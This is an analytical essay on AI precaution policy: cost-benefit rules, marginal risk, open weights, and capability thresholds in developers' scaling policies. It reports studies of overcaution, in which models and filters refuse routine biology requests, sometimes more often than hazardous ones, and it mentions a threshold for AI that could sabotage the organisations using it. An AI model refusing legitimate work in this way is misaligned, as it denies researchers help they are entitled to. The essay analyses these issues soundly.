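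Such a case is harder to make for an AI model than for a drug. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, but nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a model will help someone start an epidemic. Testers have to use harmless substitutes, and may fail to bring out what the model can do. If regulators demanded proof that a model had no dangerous abilities, perhaps no highly capable general-purpose model could pass. But regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, which suggests that AI developers should weigh the drawbacks of precaution against the harm it could prevent.

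### A rule for weighing a precaution

That comparison can be written as a simple rule. A precaution is worth taking when

p × u × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and u is the chance that someone successfully misuses it if so. L is the loss from successful misuse, r is the share of the expected harm that the precaution would prevent, and C is the cost of the precaution. C should include the benefits that legitimate users lose, such as answers to harmless questions that a cautious model refuses. L should include only losses that the attacker could not have caused without the model.

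For example, suppose a company is about to publish a model's weights and is considering whether to retrain the model first without certain biological data. All the numbers that follow are invented. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would successfully misuse it. The misuse would cause $500 billion of damage, and retraining would prevent 40% of the expected harm. Retraining is then worth

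0.5 × 0.001 × 0.4 × $500 billion = $100 million

If retraining the model costs $50 million, the company should do it. If the chance of successful misuse were instead 1 in 10,000 and everything else stayed the same, retraining would prevent only $10 million of expected harm, and the company should not pay for it. Retraining is worth its cost only if the chance is greater than 1 in 2,000.

Both sides in this example could agree on what the model can do and how bad an attack would be, and still reach opposite conclusions because they estimate u differently. That number is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on things that testing the model alone cannot settle: how many people want to cause the harm, how many of them could do it with the model's help, and how many the police would stop.

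Real estimates are at least as uncertain. Like the rule, Righetti's calculation starts with the number of people who have relevant training and ends with the likely deaths from an epidemic. He values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year. But his 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, once AI can help with both laboratory work and planning, is 0.15% to 13%. The top of that range is more than 80 times the bottom, and a tenfold difference was enough to reverse the conclusion in the invented example. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave a somewhat lower central estimate of 8,000 expected deaths a year in this scenario, compared with his 14,000.

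The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some idea of r. The institute asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the current risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. Safeguards lowered the estimate to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the increase. One developer could not achieve this alone, because the safeguards included a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

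These figures are informed guesses, and new evidence can change them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. A developer can use the rule without a precise value for u by working out how high u would have to be to justify the precaution, and then judging whether that figure is plausible.

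### Whether the rule forbids too much

The most serious objection to the rule is that a large enough loss can justify almost any restriction. Suppose someone values humanity's survival at $100 quadrillion and thinks misuse of the model could cause extinction. With the other invented numbers unchanged, retraining would be worth $200 million even if the chance of successful misuse were only 1 in 100 million. Nobody could show that the real chance was lower than that. The same reasoning could justify banning chemistry textbooks or search engines, since someone might use those to cause a catastrophe.

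Potential harm could also be a reason to keep data about viruses in a model's training. A model that knows little about viruses might fail to help scientists stop a natural pandemic, and if that possible loss is as large as the possible harm from misuse, removing the data looks reckless. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that the best way to strengthen biological security is to give responsible defenders advanced capabilities while developing safeguards. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues more broadly that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because regulation would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits.

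Supporters of precaution can avoid many of these conclusions by requiring any claim of potential harm to specify which ability would matter, who might use it, and which obstacles it would remove. Shah and colleagues follow a version of this requirement, preparing for dangers whose necessary capabilities they can foresee and deferring more speculative ones until there is more evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests asking whether the harm would spread quickly and exponentially, in which case even a cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution. Unlike an epidemic, most misuses of a chatbot do not meet that condition.

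The requirement excludes bare possibilities, but it does not establish how likely a specified route is. An imaginative person can describe a detailed route from almost any technology to a disaster, and adding details can make a story more persuasive while making it less probable. The requirement may also exclude real dangers that nobody has thought of. Shah and colleagues accept this risk partly because they expect general capabilities to improve without large jumps, leaving time to respond. In small models, however, particular abilities have appeared abruptly, so a gradual improvement in general capability might not give much warning of one dangerous skill.

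Supporters can also compare cheap measures before considering expensive ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* attributes this approach to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work critics of precaution often cite. Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and its probability is unknown, but wants regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve it.

A cheap measure can change whether an expensive one is worthwhile. In the first version of the invented example, the total expected harm was $250 million. Suppose that giving the model to a small group of testers before publication would cost $5 million and prevent 60% of that harm by revealing problems that the company could fix. That leaves $100 million of expected harm. If retraining would prevent 40% of the remainder, its benefit would be $40 million, which no longer justifies its $50 million cost. The company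 should arrange the testing but not retrain the model as well.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule on nutrition labels. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such measures usually cost less and produce information that would help estimate u. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. Their argument therefore supports reporting requirements much more than it supports a ban on publishing a model's weights.

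These replies show that someone can favour precaution without favouring a ban on everything that might be dangerous. When a very large loss could credibly occur and a precaution imposes little burden, the precaution can be worth taking even if u is quite low. The replies are much less helpful when the effective precaution is burdensome. This is often true of publishing weights, because several of the less burdensome safeguards, such as monitoring users and suspending accounts, work only while the developer controls access. If testing and data filtering do not reduce the risk enough, the developer has to decide whether to withhold the weights, and the answer may depend on the value of u, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

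## The case for waiting for evidence of added harm

Many people who oppose restrictions on AI models accept that someone could misuse the models, but doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of serious misuse well enough to justify a restriction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They say a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model of how the event comes about, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If that is right, nobody can supply the value of u that the rule for weighing precautions requires.

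Narayanan and Kapoor would look instead at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to those that already exist. In the meantime, they support early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research into how criminals actually use AI. These are close to the process measures that Casper and colleagues favour. The two sides disagree mainly about limits on what developers may train and publish.

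In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make a government's response "extraordinary": acting on anticipated harm before anyone has demonstrated it, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of making law. They think precaution is sometimes warranted, but that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. If a government banned the publication of a model's weights before anyone had misused them, the ban would have the first two. A developer can also restrict itself because of anticipated harm, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2.

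### What a model cannot know

Part of the case for waiting is that a model has limited information about its user. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline, with the harmful content on a linked web page that the model has no access to. A developer could therefore prevent a model from ever writing a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

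They make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory and complete many other steps, and most of the questions this raises are ones a bioengineer would normally ask. Guaranteeing that a model never helps an attacker would require it to refuse all help with bioengineering.

This is a good argument against expecting certainty from a model, but a safeguard can be worth having if it blocks some of an attacker's questions and very few of anyone else's. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue that this is feasible in biology because only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote 542 test questions and sorted them into three groups. A model should refuse the most dangerous group for all ordinary users, answer the second for verified researchers, and answer the third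 for everybody. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

A correction to the original essay also complicates its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception, harmful in any context. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They agreed, but said that many developers reasonably make their models refuse all nudity, because users lose far less than they would if models refused to write any emails. So developers can still use a safeguard when a model lacks context, but it will also block legitimate requests, and they have to decide whether that is acceptable.

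### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the point where an attacker tries to use what the model has produced. Email filters and browser warnings can stop phishing, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These measures also work against criminals who do not use AI, so they are useful even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

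Their 2026 essay uses software security as a precedent. The internet let self-copying programs spread through networks and cause billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to the systems they test. Restricting AI models could deprive defenders of a similar tool while well-funded attackers train their own.

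The essay also admits that the earlier transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. It says AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, which would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged in their 2024 essay that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, while developers take the profits.

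These concessions matter for a developer deciding whether to release a model now, because a defence cannot protect a hospital until someone installs it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they estimate that open-weight models would catch up within a few months. Those months could be valuable if hospitals and software companies used them to repair flaws, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on such preparations as underwhelming.

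### What refusals cost

The drawbacks of a precaution are usually easier to see than its benefits. When a model refuses to answer a scientist's question, the scientist loses time immediately, but nobody can identify an attack that the refusal prevented.

In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick described one such refusal in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a post on bede.im. Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how a soap-like compound called saponin helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find the DNA of whatever is infecting them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick gave them scores from 60% to 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 got 75%. One of the two best answers came from DeepSeek's model, which took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

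This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. Still, it shows how little a refusal may achieve when other models are available, since anyone could get the information for a few cents. For the same reason, the refusal barely inconvenienced Quick, although a researcher who relied on Claude for a long piece of work would have had to find a replacement.

Larger studies have found that such refusals are common with some models and rare with others. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in 47 sets of three, and each set described the same kind of task with different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under especially strict controls. The share of requests that a model refused ranged from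 under 1% to about 95%.

Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model distinguished the riskiest targets from the harmless ones, by subtracting its refusal rate for the harmless group from its rate for the riskiest. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79 out of 1, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. It also refused all 15 requests in a separate set designed to be clearly harmful. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it did not refuse the riskiest requests more often. Even the riskiest requests had a legitimate research purpose, so a high score does not prove that a model made the right decisions. But the comparison suggests that a model can refuse many more requests without getting better at distinguishing risky ones from harmless ones.

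*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer tasks, with data files to analyze. It included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might do. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

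The hazardous tasks were meant to be hard to spot, since the danger became clear only when a model examined the attached data. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model began reasoning. GPT-5.5, for instance, refused only 4% of routine tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen" in a request, so they may block an honest biologist who uses normal vocabulary and let a disguised request through.

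This evidence supports the claim that precautions have real and immediate drawbacks. It is weaker evidence against precaution in general, because some of the drawbacks come from crude filters that a developer could improve. None of these studies estimates what the lost research was worth, so someone using the rule from the previous section would know that C was greater than zero, but not whether it was greater than the expected harm.

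### Risks on both sides

Precautions can also create dangers. Cass Sunstein makes the best-known version of this criticism in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He considers a strong form of the principle, which requires regulation of a possible danger even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and puts the burden of proving safety on those who create the risk. He rejects it because "it leads in no directions at all". Every option in the cases he considers, including doing nothing, puts somebody at risk. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. If the regulator must avoid every step that might cause harm, it can neither approve the drug nor ban it.

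Sunstein argues that so many people find the principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so a new technology's possible harms weigh more with them than its possible benefits. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and may think about how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. They also overlook the side effects of regulation. An engineered epidemic is easier to imagine than a vaccine that arrives a year late because a model refused to help.

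That criticism applies to banning a model until its developer proves it harmless, but not to the rule in the previous section, which counts the benefits that legitimate users lose. Sunstein himself says it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weaker forms of the two principles are compatible, since both require a regulator to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. On this reading, the two camps mostly disagree about which mistakes are more likely and more harmful.

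### Assessing marginal risk step by step

People who want evidence of added harm need a way to recognise it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people can build on. The paper's 25 authors included many academics, as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in open models.

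They applied the method to the use of open models to find flaws in software automatically:

1. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or people working for a state.
2. The analyst assesses how serious the risk would be without open models. Attackers already had an advantage because they need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Skilled attackers also had fuzzers and other free tools.
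3. The analyst looks at existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and arrange protections in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. A company can monitor a closed model more easily, but looking for flaws is often legitimate, so it would be hard to tell which users were attackers.
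5. The analyst considers how easily people could defend against any added risk. Language models had already helped a widely used fuzzer to test more of the code it was checking, and defenders know their own systems better than attackers do.
6. The analyst states the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the leading tools and would invest in using them, and that improvements in the models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

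Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Anyone repeating the exercise now would have to reconsider the last three steps, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor now say that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence. The tools and defences from steps two and three still exist, but it is no longer safe to assume that the balance will hold. A finding of low risk for one generation of models is therefore weak evidence that the risk from the next will also be low.

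The method can also show that a risk is high. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image generators had considerably worsened the problem of nonconsensual sexual images. People had already made such images with photo-editing software, but open models made this much easier for non-experts, and several real incidents had occurred. By then, however, the models were so widespread and easy to run, even on a phone, that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. The researchers instead recommended action against specially adapted models and the distribution of the images. This example is difficult for the case for waiting, because the evidence of harm became convincing only after the best opportunity to prevent it had passed.

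Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They said that these six could not by themselves establish an increase in risk, but did not say that the studies were wrong. An incomplete study does not establish that there is no increase either. The method does not settle what a developer should do in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues say that it is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

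### American policy on open weights

The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that time, but also too little to conclude "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It added that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence needed for a better decision.

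NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each kind of risk, and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It wanted officials to watch the leading closed models rather than wait until an open model had hurt someone, because what closed models can do now is a good indication of what open models will be able to do later. The agency called the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during that time, because nobody can fully remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

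This is a more defensible way to wait, but it requires a government that can act quickly. NTIA said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. If open models are only several months behind closed ones, officials have only that long to notice a new ability in a closed model, decide whether it is dangerous and put a restriction into force, and legislatures usually take longer.

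Later policy remains reluctant to restrict open weights but has dropped some of the monitoring. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, and the White House then drew up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Citing three people familiar with the scheme, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would not apply to open-weight models. NTIA had wanted the government to decide which open models needed testing before release. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review later if they achieved a breakthrough in ability. Such a review would come too late to prevent the spread of a model whose weights were already public.

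The scheme is hard to judge in detail because the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, regards it as licensing in practice, although it is voluntary. If he is right, closed models face restrictions close to those Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, while open models are exempt.

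### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on what an analyst compares the new model with. If the comparison is with the most recent model, a long series of small increases in risk can pass even though nobody would have accepted the total. Bengio and colleagues warn about this problem with successive releases. It matters in practice because OpenAI has used marginal risk to assess its open model gpt-oss, and the Chinese developer Moonshot has also relied on the idea.

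Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without help from open models. Everyone agrees to allow a release if it adds no more than five, and each new model adds four.

| Release | Attacks a year before it | Attacks a year after it | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd | 104 | 108 | 4 | 8 |
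| 5th | 116 | 120 | 4 | 20 |
| 10th | 136 | 140 | 4 | 40 |

All ten releases pass, although a single model that added the same 40 attacks would have reached eight times the limit. Spreading the increase over several releases does not make the victims any better off. The second release would already have failed if it had been measured against the original 100.

Defenders of the framework can reply that the comparison with the latest model is the right one for some purposes. If the developer of the tenth model withholds it, criminals will still have the ninth, and there will be 136 attacks a year, not 100. Withholding the tenth model prevents four attacks, so the developer should weigh those four against the benefits of releasing it.

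They can also point out that the framework does not require a moving baseline. Kapoor and colleagues say analysts can use other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and give the example of comparing an open release with a more restricted one. An analyst could also compare every new model with the technology available in a fixed year.

The fifth step matters here too, because defences may improve between releases. If better security prevented three of the four extra attacks before the next model came out, ten releases would raise the yearly total to 110 instead of 140. Small steps between models would also give defenders time to see what attackers were doing and respond, which a single large step would not. But the total would still rise by ten, twice the increase everyone had agreed to allow for a single release, so better defences solve the problem only if they keep up with the models.

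The framework therefore allows a sound comparison but does not guarantee one. A developer that assesses its own model has an obvious reason to compare it with a competitor's latest release. To prevent this, an outside body could keep a running total and set an overall limit, say 120 attacks a year. The sixth release would then be the first to exceed it. Its developer could fairly complain that the model was no more dangerous than the other five, and that withholding it would prevent only four attacks.

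## Thresholds set in advance as a third position

Both sides of this argument need to know how likely someone is to misuse a model successfully, but nobody has a good estimate. The companies that build the most capable models have mostly adopted capability thresholds as a compromise. They promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. This commits them to act before anyone gets hurt, without restricting a model just because someone can think of a way to misuse it.

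Developers call such a promise an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and he describes its original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One was to make companies develop protections quickly. If a company has announced that training a model with a certain ability is unsafe without particular protections, it has to build them or hold back its own next product.

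A threshold simplifies the rule p × u × r × L > C. When the developer sets the threshold, it judges the chance of successful misuse, the possible loss, and the cost and effectiveness of the safeguards. After that it only has to estimate p, the chance that the model has the ability, and it can at least run tests for that. But the other numbers may change. If every DNA supplier began screening its orders, for example, an earlier threshold might be too strict.

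### From a route to harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer first names a route to harm, then decides how much help from a model would be too much. One route that concerns Anthropic is someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, using a model to make and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" such people with weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes a similar threshold, called High capability, for a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Neither definition quantifies "significantly" or "meaningfully".

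Nobody can test for this ability directly, so developers use harmless proxy tasks, chosen because a model that does well at them would probably do well at the dangerous task. Because a proxy can mislead, developers also need a safety margin.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined the margin in terms of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic aimed to set a warning level low enough that a model would need six times as much effective compute to go from there to the dangerous level. It also promised to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model fell just short of the warning level, Anthropic would therefore test again before the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous.

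This arithmetic works only if the developer can predict how ability grows with compute. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin and its preset list of tests with a commitment to argue, from whatever evidence it had, that a model was far enough below the threshold.

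The last step is to tie safeguards to the result. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, which covered all its models until May 2025, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of information about weapons. They target long sequences of help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take time, and the thief might be caught.

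### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having determined whether the model needed them. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but warned that a later one might. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at guiding people with no background towards making biological weapons. He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. Anthropic did rule out the need for stronger protections, and it kept the option of loosening ASL-3 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

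OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, prepare spreadsheets and take other actions for a user. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the agent was the first product that OpenAI classed as High capability for biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, and called the decision precautionary. It gave the same explanation in the *GPT-5* system card when it classed that model's reasoning version as High. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recommended this approach to other developers in *Risky Business*.

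It is unclear how much the test results influenced OpenAI's classification of Agent. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, Agent performed much like o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classed as High. Agent's ability to act for a user might explain the different classification, since it could help a novice more than a chatbot with the same knowledge. OpenAI may also have become less confident that low scores meant low risk. Either way, the decision depended on judgement as well as scores. The High classification also changed OpenAI's argument for releasing the model, which for the first time relied on safeguards and not just on the model's lack of ability.

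### Who has to prove what

Both companies added safeguards because they could not show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic's policy required this, since it applied the stronger safeguards to any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on some test is 70 or higher, but the test can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. A model that scores 65 could have a true score anywhere from 55 to 75, so nobody can prove from the test whether it is dangerous. If people who fear the model have to prove that it is dangerous, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the developer has to prove that it isn't, the developer must add stronger ones. For any score between 60 and 80, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. With a test accurate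 to within 3 points, that would be true only between 67 and 73.

One good reason to put the burden on the developer is that it has the weights, the training records and the money for testing, while outsiders usually have only limited access. Another is that the burden gives the developer an incentive to improve its tests, because a more precise test could free it from unnecessary safeguards.

But the developer may never be able to meet the burden. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial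 finished.

If every new model falls in this zone, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need safeguards, and the safeguards become permanent. Something like this has happened at Anthropic. The company recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday work, and the model's *System Card* (2026) describes the same expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic had applied to Fable 5 and 5.1.

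Sunstein's objection to making those who create a risk prove that their activity is safe has less force here, because a developer that cannot prove its model is safe has to add filters and security rather than abandon the model. The objection has more force for open-weight models, because their developers cannot rely on filters after release. For them, the same burden of proof could amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

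### How the companies have revised their promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table gives three of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version. The fourth concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

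| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | The argument should also cover well-funded groups, and the weights will probably need much stronger security |
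| A model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of AI development and publish reports on risk | The argument should also cover attackers backed by leading states, and the developer's own staff |

Anthropic explains the change by pointing to competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic also says that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest security level it proposed for model weights was "currently not possible".

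Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases. If it is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it at least matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when keeping to a fixed threshold would be hardest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but does not commit to one.

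The new policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant. These rules make the reasoning more visible, but if several companies argue this way, the moving baseline described in the previous section could still let the total risk rise.

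Critics had already accused Anthropic of moving its thresholds. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection of the weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which they were more likely to do with clever prompts than by stealing the weights.

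That explanation is reasonable, but a promise is worth less if a company can rewrite it just before it becomes binding. Still, the thresholds did change what companies did. Anthropic built better classifiers to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it feared that other developers would use the February revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

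Competitors' frameworks already allowed some flexibility. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two levels. High covers abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* presents many of the safeguards as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they will protect society only if other developers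 adopt them too.

A threshold can be unclear even when it is stated in numbers. One way a model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is by doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. If a year's work would normally multiply effective compute by 9, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), because two years of progress would fit into one. But somebody still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

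### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 is an example of what a developer can do with a model that has crossed a threshold. Like the first Fable and Mythos, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Organisations doing legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications still send flagged questions about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8 and send those about biology to Claude Opus 5.

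The difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is small for much scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. But a virologist whose questions often set off the filters could still have serious problems that these averages don't show.

Anthropic has adjusted these filters several times. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that when the original Fable 5 launched, its safeguards came into effect in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic therefore corrected an overcautious filter without giving up the threshold.

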